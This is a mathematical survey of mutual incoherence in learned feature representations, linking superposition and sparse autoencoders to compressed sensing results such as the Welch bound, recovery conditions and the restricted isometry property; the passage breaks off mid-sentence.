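# Mutual incoherence of learned feature representations in neural networks

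## What mutual incoherence means and why it is asked of neural networks

A set of directions in a vector space is mutually incoherent when every two of them are close to perpendicular. The term comes from signal processing, where engineers design such sets. In compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, near-perpendicular directions make it possible to add a few signals together and still tell them apart. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained neural networks compute, ask whether the same property arises by itself during training. "Coherence" here is a measure of geometric similarity, unrelated to whether a language model writes coherent text.

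### Features as directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces d numbers, called its activations. These form a vector, so each input corresponds to a point in d-dimensional space, and each neuron is one coordinate. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that language models have only thousands of dimensions per layer yet seem to represent millions of distinct concepts.

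A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is French" or "the picture contains a dog". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activations are a sum of such directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as an approximate equation:

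h ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here h is the activation vector, m is the number of features, and zᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input. The vector aᵢ is the feature direction, which the network adds to the activations when feature i is active. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) also require that the values are never negative and that at most k of them are nonzero on any one input, with k much smaller than d. This second condition, sparsity, fits the observation that a sentence touches on very few of the possible topics. The network can compute zᵢ from the text in an arbitrarily complicated way, because only the final sum has to be linear.

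Some early evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of additivity in an image network. The activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball were close to the activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples showed the same effect in the activations but not in the raw pixels. The picture fits less well for the months of the year, which lie on a circle in some language models, because a circle is awkward to describe as a list of unrelated directions.

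A more basic difficulty is that researchers have no settled list of features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022): any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They preferred the last but admitted that it is slightly circular. The choice matters because incoherence depends on the angles between the directions of all the features on the list. If "cat" and "car" have perpendicular directions and someone also counts the mixture "cat plus car" as a feature, its direction is only 45° from each of the other two. The list is then no longer incoherent, although the network has not changed.

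### Overlap and coherence

When every feature direction is scaled to length one, the overlap of two directions is their inner product ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The Gram matrix is the m × m table of all these overlaps, with ones on its diagonal. In signal processing, a set of directions used to build signals is called a dictionary, and each direction is called an atom. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the space has dimensions (m > d).

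The mutual coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest absolute overlap between any two different atoms, and a dictionary with small μ is incoherent. Since d dimensions hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, an overcomplete dictionary cannot reach μ = 0. The least value that m unit vectors in d dimensions can possibly have is at least the Welch bound, a classical result of frame theory:

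μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate these quantities with colours in a plane. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). Each pair of vectors is 120° apart and has an overlap of −1/2, so the Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, and μ = 1/2. With m = 3 and d = 2, the Welch bound is also √(1/4) = 1/2, so no three unit vectors in a plane can have a smaller μ.

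The inner product of h with a colour's direction gives the reading for that colour. If only red is active, at strength 1, the readings for red, green and blue are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative readings are interference, the error that an active feature causes in the readings of others. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both and makes recovery exact, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows for this arrangement. With red and green both at full strength, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right colours at half their strength. With all three equally active, the directions cancel and white becomes indistinguishable from black. With partial cancellation, a salmon with red, green and blue values of (1, 2/3, 2/3) lands on the same point as a dark red with (1/3, 0, 0). If at most two colours may be active,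 the salmon is excluded and every remaining point has a single interpretation. Sparsity therefore partly substitutes for perpendicular directions.

The reading need not use the feature direction itself. Write bᵢ for the readout direction of feature i, the vector whose inner product with the activations estimates zᵢ. Then

⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

where the sum runs over all the other features and is the interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, draw the consequence with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are far from perpendicular. Both remain perfectly readable, because the readout for "cat" is perpendicular to the direction of "happy" and the other way round. Strictly, then, a linear reading needs small overlaps between readouts and the *other* features' directions.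 Small overlaps among the feature directions are one way to get there, and the natural way when the same vector serves for both.

μ depends on the single worst pair. A second summary, the mean squared overlap, averages the squares of the overlaps over all pairs, and the two can disagree completely. Take d perpendicular unit vectors and list each of them twice, so that m = 2d. For d = 1,000 the mean squared overlap is 1/1,999, the least that any 2,000 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions can have. Yet μ = 1, since each vector coincides with its copy and no decoder could separate the two features. Dictionaries with the least possible mean squared overlap are called tight frames; if all their absolute overlaps are also equal, as in the colour example, they are equiangular and reach the Welch bound. Whether pushing the average down during training also pushes the maximum down is less obvious than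 it sounds. Levine lists it as an open problem, even for the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied.

### Superposition and polysemanticity

Interest in incoherence grew out of the question of why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis as an explanation. A network in superposition represents more recoverable features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which, according to the hypothesis, are almost perpendicular. The number of directions that fit into d dimensions with all absolute overlaps below a fixed ε grows exponentially with d. Overlapping features interfere with each other, but as long as few are active at once, this may hurt the network's performance less than leaving features out would.

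Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since with more features than neurons at least two features must share one. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as a simple example from Shi and colleagues shows. A layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature lies along a different neuron's axis, so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The overlap between the directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, as it was before the rotation, so μ is still 0 and nothing is in superposition. Rotating back restores the original code without loss. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction and adds that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition when the network represents features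 non-linearly.

Labelling neurons therefore cannot show whether a network's features are incoherent, because polysemantic neurons can occur both when μ = 0 and when μ is close to 1. In some places the coordinate axes have no special meaning. For example, no operation in a transformer singles out the coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector that its layers read from and write to. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

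The same argument exposes a weakness in overlaps. Elhage and colleagues make it for any invertible linear map, including stretches, which change angles. For example, a suitable stretch of the plane makes two directions at 45° perpendicular. An overlap therefore depends on the choice of inner product, and using the ordinary one in the model's stored coordinates is a convention. Levine describes an alternative by Park, Choe and Veitch, a "causal inner product" under which concepts that vary independently should be perpendicular. An overcomplete dictionary has some overlap under any inner product, but the size of particular overlaps depends on which one is used.

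### How a sparse autoencoder estimates the directions

The designer of a compressed-sensing system knows the dictionary, but researchers studying a trained network see only the activations and must infer both the directions and the feature values from them. This task is called dictionary learning. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few atoms. Its encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which gives one non-negative coefficient per atom. Its decoder multiplies each atom, a column of the decoder matrix, by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training reduces the reconstruction error together with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, so that most of them end at zero. The atoms are kept at length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening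 the atoms to compensate.

The decoder outputs a sparse non-negative sum of directions, which is the form the linear representation hypothesis assumes for activations. If the hypothesis holds and training succeeds, the coefficients estimate the zᵢ and the decoder columns estimate the aᵢ, while the encoder's rows act as readout directions. The interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* gives some direct support for this from artificial data. It generated signals from known directions and found that the decoder weights approximated them. A language model has no known directions to compare against, and Levine raises the possibility that an SAE merely imposes a coordinate system in which the activations are easy to describe.

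### Three forms of the question

"Are learned features incoherent?" can mean at least three things, and the same dictionary can pass one test and fail another.

One version of the question is whether the features are more incoherent than random unit vectors with the same d and m. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so small overlaps alone are weak evidence that training had an effect. For d = 4,096 and m = 65,536, a typical random overlap is about 1/√d, or 0.016. For random ±1 vectors scaled to length one, a standard probability bound that Garg and colleagues use guarantees, with 99% probability, that none of the two billion pairs has an overlap above 0.115. A trained dictionary whose largest overlap was 0.1 would look impressively incoherent, but random vectors would have roughly the same largest overlap.

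A stricter question is whether the features are as incoherent as possible. μ is then compared with the Welch bound, and the mean squared overlap with its value for a tight frame. At the same sizes, the Welch bound is 0.015, several times below the largest overlap among random vectors, so training has considerable room to reduce μ below its random value. It has hardly any room to reduce the mean squared overlap, whose minimum is only about 6% below the random value of 1/d. In very overcomplete dictionaries, this average can therefore be used to detect features that are more crowded than random vectors, but it hardly differs from the random value when they are better spread.

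The weakest version of the question is whether the features are incoherent enough to be read. The answer depends on the angles between them, the number of active features, the decoder and the tolerable error. Garg and colleagues show that if each feature's own direction serves as its readout and the values lie between −1 and 1, the interference stays below kμ, where k is the number of active features. A small μ therefore guarantees little when k is large. Features can sometimes be read even when μ is large. Shi and colleagues put two features into a single dimension as +1 and −1, so that μ = 1, and let each be active independently with probability p. A decoder with a ReLU errs only when both are active. At p = 0.01 it accounts for 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder accounts for only 50% at every p.

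All three versions assume that overlap is harmful, which is open to doubt. Prieto and colleagues point out that related features in real language models cluster together instead of spreading out. They argue that when features tend to occur together, the interference between them can help to reconstruct them.

Overlap between feature directions affects how one can use a feature once it has been found. In probing, one tests whether a linear function of the activations predicts a property. For example, a good probe for grammatical number should indicate a plural subject after the words "The keys on the table". If the probe uses the feature direction itself, and another feature's direction overlaps it by 0.1, then that other feature at strength 5 adds 0.5 to the reading. This can make the probe indicate a plural subject when the subject is singular.

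The same arithmetic applies to steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make "are" more likely than "is" as the next word. If two feature directions overlap by 0.1, adding one at strength 5 also raises the reading of the other by 0.5. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) treats this spillover as a fundamental limit on interventions, because editing one feature inevitably affects others when their directions are not perpendicular. In several chat models, a single direction both predicts whether the model will refuse a request and, when added or subtracted, switches refusal on or off. The side effects of adding or subtracting it depend on which other feature directions overlap it.

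Using dictionary learning to measure incoherence is partly circular, because the mathematical guarantees that a sparse method will recover the right code are strongest when the dictionary is incoherent. According to Levine, it is an open problem how small μ must be for an SAE's objective to return the true directions, given how sparse and correlated the features are, and when the objective will instead merge two features that often occur together into one atom. SAEs are the main instrument for measuring the overlaps of unknown features, but their guarantees are weakest where those overlaps are large.

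## Dictionaries designed to be incoherent in compressed sensing

The guarantees for sparse methods come from signal processing, where engineers fix the dictionary in advance and only the coefficients are unknown. If the atoms are the columns of a d × m matrix A, a signal h with coefficients z is h = Az. An overcomplete dictionary gives d equations for more than d unknowns, so infinitely many coefficient vectors, or codes, produce the same signal. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) ask when the code with the fewest nonzero entries is unique and how to compute it. They motivate the problem with signals that mix two kinds of structure. Sinusoids represent musical tones with few coefficients, and wavelets (short, localised waves) do the same for edges in images. Joining the two bases gives a dictionary suited to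 signals that contain both.

Compressed sensing uses the same equation, but z is the unknown signal, with m entries of which k are nonzero, and A describes a measuring device that delivers only d numbers. In both settings, the coherence of A limits how large k can be.

### The Welch bound from rank and trace

The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, follows from two facts about the Gram matrix AᵀA. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is m, because every atom has length one. Its rank is at most d, because the atoms lie in a d-dimensional space. It therefore has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, λ₁, …, λ_d, which add up to m.

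In a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of all the entries. Since d numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, here to m/d,

Σᵢⱼ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩² = λ₁² + … + λ_d² ≥ d(m/d)² = m²/d.

The diagonal contributes m to this total. Subtracting it and dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries, m(m − 1), gives

mean squared overlap ≥ (m²/d − m) / (m(m − 1)) = (m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

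The largest squared overlap is at least the mean, so the square root of the right-hand side is a lower bound on μ, called the Welch bound. Strohmer and Heath use this argument in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* to show that equality holds only when the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, which makes the dictionary a tight frame, and the absolute overlaps are all equal. Perpendicular vectors that each appear twice meet only the first condition.

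### Dictionaries with small overlaps

A classical incoherent dictionary consists of d spikes and d sinusoids. A spike is a signal that equals 1 at one moment and 0 at all others. A complex sinusoid of length one has entries of magnitude 1/√d. Its inner product with a spike picks out one entry, so every spike overlaps every sinusoid by exactly 1/√d, while atoms of the same kind are perpendicular. No pair of orthonormal bases has a smaller μ, because the squared overlaps of one atom with all d atoms of the other basis add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/d or more. The Welch bound for m = 2d is 1/√(2d − 1), about 30% lower than this dictionary's μ. In *Uncertainty principles and ideal atomic decomposition*, Donoho and Huo (2001) asked whether one can recover the exact atoms of a signal built from this dictionary.

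More bases can be added without increasing μ. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, describe mutually unbiased bases, in which every atom overlaps every atom of every other basis by 1/√d. When d is a power of a prime, the maximum number of such bases in d-dimensional complex space is d + 1. Together they contain d² + d atoms, and μ is still 1/√d. For other dimensions the maximum number is unknown, even for d = 6.

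Equiangular tight frames reach the Welch bound. The simplest are the d + 1 corners of a regular simplex in d dimensions, where every pair of vectors overlaps by −1/d. The three colours in a plane are the case d = 2. *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues, 2012) gives another example, with 16 vectors in six dimensions. Each vector has three nonzero entries of ±1/√3, arranged so that every pair overlaps by ±1/3.

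Such frames exist only for some sizes. In real space m can be at most d(d + 1)/2, and many smaller values of m also fail. For example, five unit vectors in three dimensions would need absolute overlaps of 1/√6, or about 0.41, to meet the Welch bound, but the best arrangement has μ = 1/√5, or about 0.45. Strohmer and Heath therefore define a Grassmannian frame as a set of m unit vectors with the smallest possible μ, whether or not it equals the Welch bound. Finding one means arranging m lines through the origin so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible.

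A random dictionary can be made without a special construction by drawing every entry from a Gaussian distribution and scaling each column to length one. Two columns typically overlap by about 1/√d, but among roughly m²/2 pairs, a few overlap much more by chance. As a rule of thumb, this raises μ to about √(4 ln m / d).

### Why a sparse code is unique

A small μ prevents small groups of atoms from cancelling each other. Suppose that s atoms with nonzero coefficients v₁, …, v_s add up to zero, and let vᵢ be the coefficient with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with aᵢ gives

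vᵢ = −Σ vⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

where the sum runs over the other s − 1 atoms. No term on the right is larger than μ|vᵢ| in absolute value, so |vᵢ| ≤ (s − 1)μ|vᵢ|, and therefore s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The smallest number of linearly dependent atoms, which Donoho and Elad named the spark of the dictionary, is thus at least 1 + 1/μ.

Now suppose that a signal has one code with k nonzero entries and another with k′. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most k + k′ atoms that adds up to zero, so k + k′ ≥ 1 + 1/μ. It follows that if

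k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2,

then k′ is larger than k, and every other code for the signal needs more atoms. Tropp (2010), in *The Sparsity Gap*, traces the history of this result. Donoho and Huo proved it for pairs of orthonormal bases, Gribonval and Nielsen for every dictionary, and Donoho and Elad derived it from a more general statement about the spark.

The 16 vectors in six dimensions show that the condition cannot be weakened in general. They have μ = 1/3, so the condition requires k < 2. With suitable signs, four of the vectors add up to zero. Two of them can therefore produce the same signal as the other two, so codes with k = 2 are not always unique.

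If a dictionary consists of two orthonormal bases, codes are unique for all k < 1/μ, about twice the general limit. For spikes and sinusoids with d = 4,096, codes are unique up to k = 63. Uniqueness fails at k = 64 because 64 equal spikes, spaced 64 steps apart, are also a sum of 64 sinusoids.

Knowing the signs of the coefficients helps too. The theorem allows negative coefficients, so for three colours in a plane, where μ = 1/2, it covers only k = 1. But if strengths cannot be negative, a mixture of any two colours is unambiguous. A ReLU also keeps a sparse autoencoder's coefficients from being negative, so a guarantee that ignores signs can understate what the code can distinguish.

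### How algorithms find the code

The sparsest code can be hard to find even when it is unique. There are about 10²² ways to choose five atoms from 65,536, and finding the sparsest code is NP-hard for general dictionaries. Two practical methods nevertheless find it under the same condition that guarantees uniqueness.

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the code one atom at a time. It selects the atom whose inner product with the signal has the largest absolute value. It then finds the best fit to the signal using the atoms selected so far, subtracts that fit from the signal and repeats the search on the remainder.

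A short calculation shows why incoherence makes the selection correct. Suppose the signal contains k atoms and the largest coefficient has absolute value Z. The reading for the atom with that coefficient is at least Z − (k − 1)μZ, since each of the other atoms can take away at most μZ. The reading for an atom that is absent from the signal is at most kμZ. The algorithm therefore selects an atom that is present whenever

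kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ,

which rearranges to k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. With μ = 0.1 and k = 5, for example, the largest coefficient produces a reading of at least 0.6Z, while absent atoms stay at or below 0.5Z. With k = 6 the two limits are 0.5Z and 0.6Z, and a wrong atom could win. After a correct selection, the remainder is still a combination of the original k atoms, so the argument applies again. It is also perpendicular to the atoms already selected, so none of them comes up twice, and k steps recover the whole code.

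Basis pursuit instead chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all codes that reproduce the signal exactly. This turns the search into a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder often has the same form.

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved that orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both recover the true code if a single criterion holds. For each atom absent from the signal, the combination of the signal's k atoms that best approximates it must have coefficients whose absolute values sum to less than 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit then never selects a wrong atom. Basis pursuit, which picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, also succeeds, because replacing each absent atom in a rival code with its combination of the true atoms gives the true code and lowers that sum. The criterion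 holds for every choice of k atoms if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

These methods can fail to find a code even when it is unique. For two orthonormal bases, Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, improved the limit for basis pursuit to about 0.914/μ, which Feuer and Nemirovsky later showed to be the best possible. With μ = 1/64, basis pursuit is guaranteed to find the code for k up to 58, while the code is guaranteed to be unique for k up to 63.

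Real signals are rarely exact sums of k atoms. For k ≤ 1/(3μ), Tropp shows that the error of orthogonal matching pursuit is at most √(1 + 6k) times that of the best approximation with k atoms. At k = 22 that factor is 11.5, so the bound is more useful for understanding how the method behaves than for predicting its accuracy in practice. Both algorithms also run a new search for each signal, whereas a layer that reads features with one fixed linear map does no search.

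### The square-root bottleneck

A dictionary extracted from a language model could realistically have d = 4,096 and m = 65,536. It is unclear whether any dictionary of this size can reach the Welch bound of about 0.015, but mutually unbiased bases come close. Since 4,096 is a power of 2, one can combine sixteen such bases in complex space to get 65,536 atoms with μ = 1/64.

For random vectors, the overlaps have a standard deviation of 1/64 and are nearly Gaussian. Among 2.1 billion pairs, one expects about one whose absolute overlap exceeds 6.2 standard deviations, so μ is about 0.097. Substituting these values into the recovery condition gives the following guarantees:

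| Dictionary with d = 4,096 and m = 65,536 | μ | Recovery guaranteed up to |
|---|---|---|
| At the Welch bound, if one exists | 0.0151 | k = 33 |
| Sixteen mutually unbiased bases | 0.0156 | k = 32 |
| Random unit vectors | about 0.097 | k = 5 |

Even an ideal dictionary with 4,096 dimensions thus has a guarantee for at most 33 active atoms. When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d, so the condition covers at most about √d/2 active atoms, a limit known as the square-root bottleneck. A guarantee for 1,000 active atoms would require about four million dimensions.

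The bottleneck comes partly from the method of proof, which assumes that every active atom interferes by the largest possible amount and with the same sign. In a random dictionary, typical overlaps are much smaller than μ and their signs vary, so much of the interference cancels. With 100 active atoms of equal strength, the worst-case estimate of the interference is about ten times the strength of one atom, while the typical value is √100/64, or about 0.16 times.

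The worst-case bound from μ can greatly underestimate how many active atoms a code can have and still be unique. Bruckstein and colleagues note that any d columns of a Gaussian random matrix are linearly independent with probability 1. In the worked case, every code with up to 2,048 active atoms is therefore unique, although μ guarantees this only up to five. Uniqueness alone has little practical value, because two very different codes can produce nearly the same signal, and a little noise then makes them indistinguishable. To support larger k, a dictionary must also map different sparse codes to clearly different signals.

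### Guarantees for larger k

#### Adding up the overlaps

μ treats a dictionary with one close pair like a dictionary in which every pair is close. Tropp's cumulative coherence, also known as the Babel function, distinguishes them. For a given k, it takes one atom and k others, adds up the absolute overlaps, and reports the largest total that any such choice gives:

μ₁(k) = max Σ |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩|,

where the sum runs over k atoms aⱼ other than aᵢ. It equals μ for k = 1 and never exceeds kμ. Both algorithms recover every code with k active atoms if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1.

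Tropp illustrates the difference with an infinite sequence of decaying signals, each starting one step after the last. Atoms i and j overlap by β^|i−j|, so each atom is close to its neighbours and almost perpendicular to distant atoms. For β = 1/5, μ is 0.2 and the simple condition holds only up to k = 2. The cumulative coherence stays below 2β/(1 − β) = 1/2 for any number of atoms, so the algorithms recover any finite combination.

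This refinement helps when close atoms form small groups. In an equiangular tight frame, all overlaps are equal, so μ₁(k) = kμ and the guarantee does not improve. For the random dictionary in the worked case, the refinement raises the guarantee only from five active atoms to six or seven, by a rough estimate.

#### Preserving the lengths of sparse codes

Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced a stronger requirement, the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has this property at sparsity k, with constant δ, if

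(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most k nonzero entries. Any k atoms then behave almost like perpendicular vectors, not just any two. The difference between two codes with k active atoms has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the property at sparsity 2k keeps the corresponding signals apart. If δ is below 1/3 at that level, basis pursuit recovers every code with k active atoms exactly. When the measurements contain noise, the recovered code's error is at most a constant times the size of the noise.

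One can derive this property from μ, but the bottleneck remains. Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues of a matrix using sums of the absolute entries in its rows, gives δ ≤ (k − 1)μ. In the worked case, with μ at the Welch bound, this proves recovery only up to k = 11, a weaker result than the direct argument gives.

Random matrices do much better. As the textbook by Bandeira and colleagues shows, a suitably scaled Gaussian matrix has the property with high probability once

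d ≥ C k log(m/k)

for some constant C. The number of dimensions now grows almost in proportion to k instead of k². The value of C matters for any particular network, but if it were 2, then d = 4,096 and m = 65,536 would allow about 400 active atoms.

The textbook also illustrates the transition with an experiment on signals with 100 entries, k of them nonzero. The experiment varied the number of measurements from 1 to 100 and k from 1 up to the number of measurements, and ran basis pursuit on 50 random examples for each combination. Basis pursuit went abruptly from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding as the number of measurements crossed a threshold that depended on k.

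*Signal Recovery from Random Measurements via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Tropp and Gilbert, 2007) showed a similar improvement for the greedy method, which reliably recovers a k-sparse signal from about k log m random measurements, where earlier results had required about k².

Random dictionaries therefore have a larger μ than the best designed ones but support much longer codes. Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues show that one family of equiangular tight frames, which includes the 16 vectors in six dimensions, contains linearly dependent sets of only about √(2d) atoms, so these frames cannot pass the square-root bottleneck even though their μ is as small as possible. A learned dictionary's distance from the Welch bound is thus an incomplete measure of how many features one could recover from it.

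The restricted isometry property is a better measure, but checking it for a given matrix is NP-hard, and proving it for an explicit construction is also difficult. Jean Bourgain and colleagues constructed a matrix that passes the square-root bottleneck without unproved assumptions, but only slightly, with k of order d^(1/2 + ε) for a small positive ε. *On Compressed Sensing Matrices Breaking the Square-Root Bottleneck* (2020) gives another construction, based on higher power residues modulo primes, but the proof depends on an open conjecture about generalized Paley graphs. Researchers can calculate μ for a dictionary extracted from a network, but they have no practical way to certify that it has the restricted isometry property.

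#### Typical codes instead of all codes

Both kinds of guarantee so far hold for every set of k atoms. A guarantee that holds only for most sets allows much larger k. In Tropp's 2010 paper, the dictionary is a tight frame with μ below c/log m, where c is a constant. If k atoms are chosen at random, with k up to about cd/log m, and their coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution, the resulting code is almost always the unique sparsest one.

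The result uses the low mean squared overlap of a tight frame to control interference from a typical set of atoms, and a limit on μ to exclude exceptionally close pairs. This limit is much looser than 1/√d for large d. Continuous random coefficients also exclude coincidences such as the comb, which has two equally short codes only because its spikes have exactly equal heights.

For dictionaries with μ ≤ 1/√d, Tropp also proves a result that does not require the atoms to be chosen at random. Suppose a signal combines any linearly independent set of up to d/3 atoms, with coefficients drawn at random. Even if this code for the signal is not unique, any other code with the same number of atoms almost surely shares at least half of them. The result does not provide an algorithm for finding these codes.

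Basis pursuit also has average-case guarantees. For a tight frame with sufficiently small μ, it recovers most codes with random atoms and random signs when d is of order k log m. Bandeira and colleagues warn in their textbook that this randomness is hard to justify for real signals. In natural images, for example, the large wavelet coefficients cluster along edges. Features of text also tend to occur together, as Prieto and colleagues emphasise, so a guarantee for randomly chosen atoms may not cover the combinations that are most common in a language model's inputs.

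### Dictionaries learned from data

Signal processing also uses dictionaries that are learned from example signals instead of designed. *K-SVD*, by Aharon, Elad and colleagues, introduced a widely used algorithm for learning the atoms. It alternates between finding a sparse code for each example with the dictionary fixed, usually by a pursuit method, and updating the atoms one at a time. To update an atom, it takes the examples that use it, subtracts the contributions of all other atoms, and replaces the atom with the direction that best accounts for what remains.

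Neither step pushes atoms apart. The algorithm reduces the reconstruction error under a limit on the number of active atoms, and if the data contain two similar patterns, it can lower the error by giving each its own atom, which makes the dictionary highly coherent. Suppose that each example contains one of two patterns whose directions are 10° apart, and that a code may use only one atom. The best two-atom dictionary consists of the patterns themselves. It reconstructs every example perfectly, and its μ is cos 10°, or about 0.985.

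Later methods added incoherence as a separate goal. INK-SVD, by Mailhé, Barchiesi and Plumbley, adds a step to K-SVD that rotates two atoms apart, within the plane they span, whenever they overlap by more than a chosen limit. A later method by Barchiesi and Plumbley adjusts all the overlaps together. It reduces the entries of the Gram matrix that exceed the limit, restores the rank to d, and then rotates the whole dictionary to fit the data better. The rotation leaves every overlap unchanged, so it can recover some accuracy without raising μ.

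An upper limit on μ rules out some dictionaries, so it can never improve the best possible reconstruction of the training data at a given sparsity. If the two atoms in the example must be at least 60° apart, the best choice is to place one halfway between the patterns and use it for both. The error is only about 0.8% of each example's squared length, but the code no longer shows which pattern was present. Allowing two active atoms would restore exact reconstruction but make the code less sparse. An incoherence constraint can therefore make the coefficients easier to recover but less faithful to the patterns in the data.

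Incoherence is also useful when the true dictionary is unknown. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) describes an algorithm that recovers the atoms of such a dictionary from sparse samples. It first groups samples that share an atom, then finds the direction in which each group varies most. Other atoms add variance in proportion to their squared overlaps with the shared atom, so the shared atom's direction stands out when the overlaps are small. K-SVD also finds directions of large variance, but it forms the groups using its current guess of the dictionary. It is harder to tell whether such methods can identify a network's own directions from its activations, since nobody knows whether those directions are incoherent.

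### Recovering a signal without recovering its coefficients

Coherence does less harm when the goal is to recover the signal rather than its coefficients. *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries* (Candès, Eldar and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a dictionary whose first two atoms are identical. If a signal equals that atom, one can assign the whole coefficient to either copy or split it between them. No method can determine which assignment was originally used, but every such assignment gives the same signal.

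Many useful dictionaries are highly coherent. The standard Fourier basis contains d regularly spaced frequencies, and a tone that falls between two of them needs many coefficients. Adding the frequencies halfway between them makes such a tone easier to represent, but neighbouring atoms then overlap by about 0.64. The general recovery condition then guarantees recovery only for k = 1. Curvelets, which represent curved edges in images, also overlap strongly with their neighbours.

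Candès and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for the signal directly. Of all signals that fit the measurements, their method selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute inner products with the atoms. They prove that it works for any tight frame, even with μ = 1, if the number of Gaussian random measurements is of order k log(m/k). The error depends on the noise and on the total size of the inner products left after removing the k largest.

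The last condition excludes some signals. An edge overlaps strongly with a few neighbouring curvelets and very little with the rest, so its list of inner products falls off quickly. A spike in the dictionary of spikes and sinusoids overlaps equally with all d sinusoids, so its list has a long tail. The theorem can therefore give a better bound for a coherent dictionary than for an incoherent one.

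In interpretability, researchers can already record the whole signal, the activation vector h, and want to know which features are active in it. If the atoms for "French" and "Canadian" are almost identical, a code can reconstruct h accurately even when it uses the "Canadian" atom for a French text, so a low reconstruction error does not show that the right features are active in the code.

In magnetic resonance imaging, the physics of the scanner limits measurements to Fourier coefficients, and the operator can choose only which ones to record. The textbook by Bandeira and colleagues shows a test image that basis pursuit reconstructs from a random 30% of these coefficients, using the image's sparsity in wavelets. Engineers know the measurements and the wavelets, so they can calculate the overlaps between them in advance and change the sampling pattern if necessary.

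The feature directions in a trained network are a by-product of training on another objective, such as predicting the next word, rather than a deliberate choice. Compressed sensing theorems require a known dictionary, so researchers must estimate a network's dictionary from its activations before applying them.

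## How much overlap a network's linear readouts can tolerate

Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit run a new search for every signal, which a single layer of a neural network cannot do. A layer starts by taking inner products of its incoming activations with directions that are the same for every input. Each neuron takes the inner product with a fixed weight vector, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function such as the ReLU. A transformer's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, also start by multiplying the activations by fixed matrices.

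Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that h = Az, where the columns of A are the feature directions. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a fixed readout direction bᵢ whose inner product with h is close to zᵢ. The second claim does not follow from the first. Compressed sensing recovers k-sparse codes when d is of order k log(m/k), but its decoder solves an optimisation problem. Recovering the features with fixed inner products requires more dimensions.

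### Reading every sparse input with one linear map

Garg and colleagues' main theorem concerns the smallest d for which some choice of feature directions and readouts works on all sparse inputs. "Works" means that every reading is within ε of the true value, for every z with at most k nonzero entries between −1 and 1. They prove that

d of order k² log m / ε² is enough,

and that, for a fixed ε, d must be at least of order

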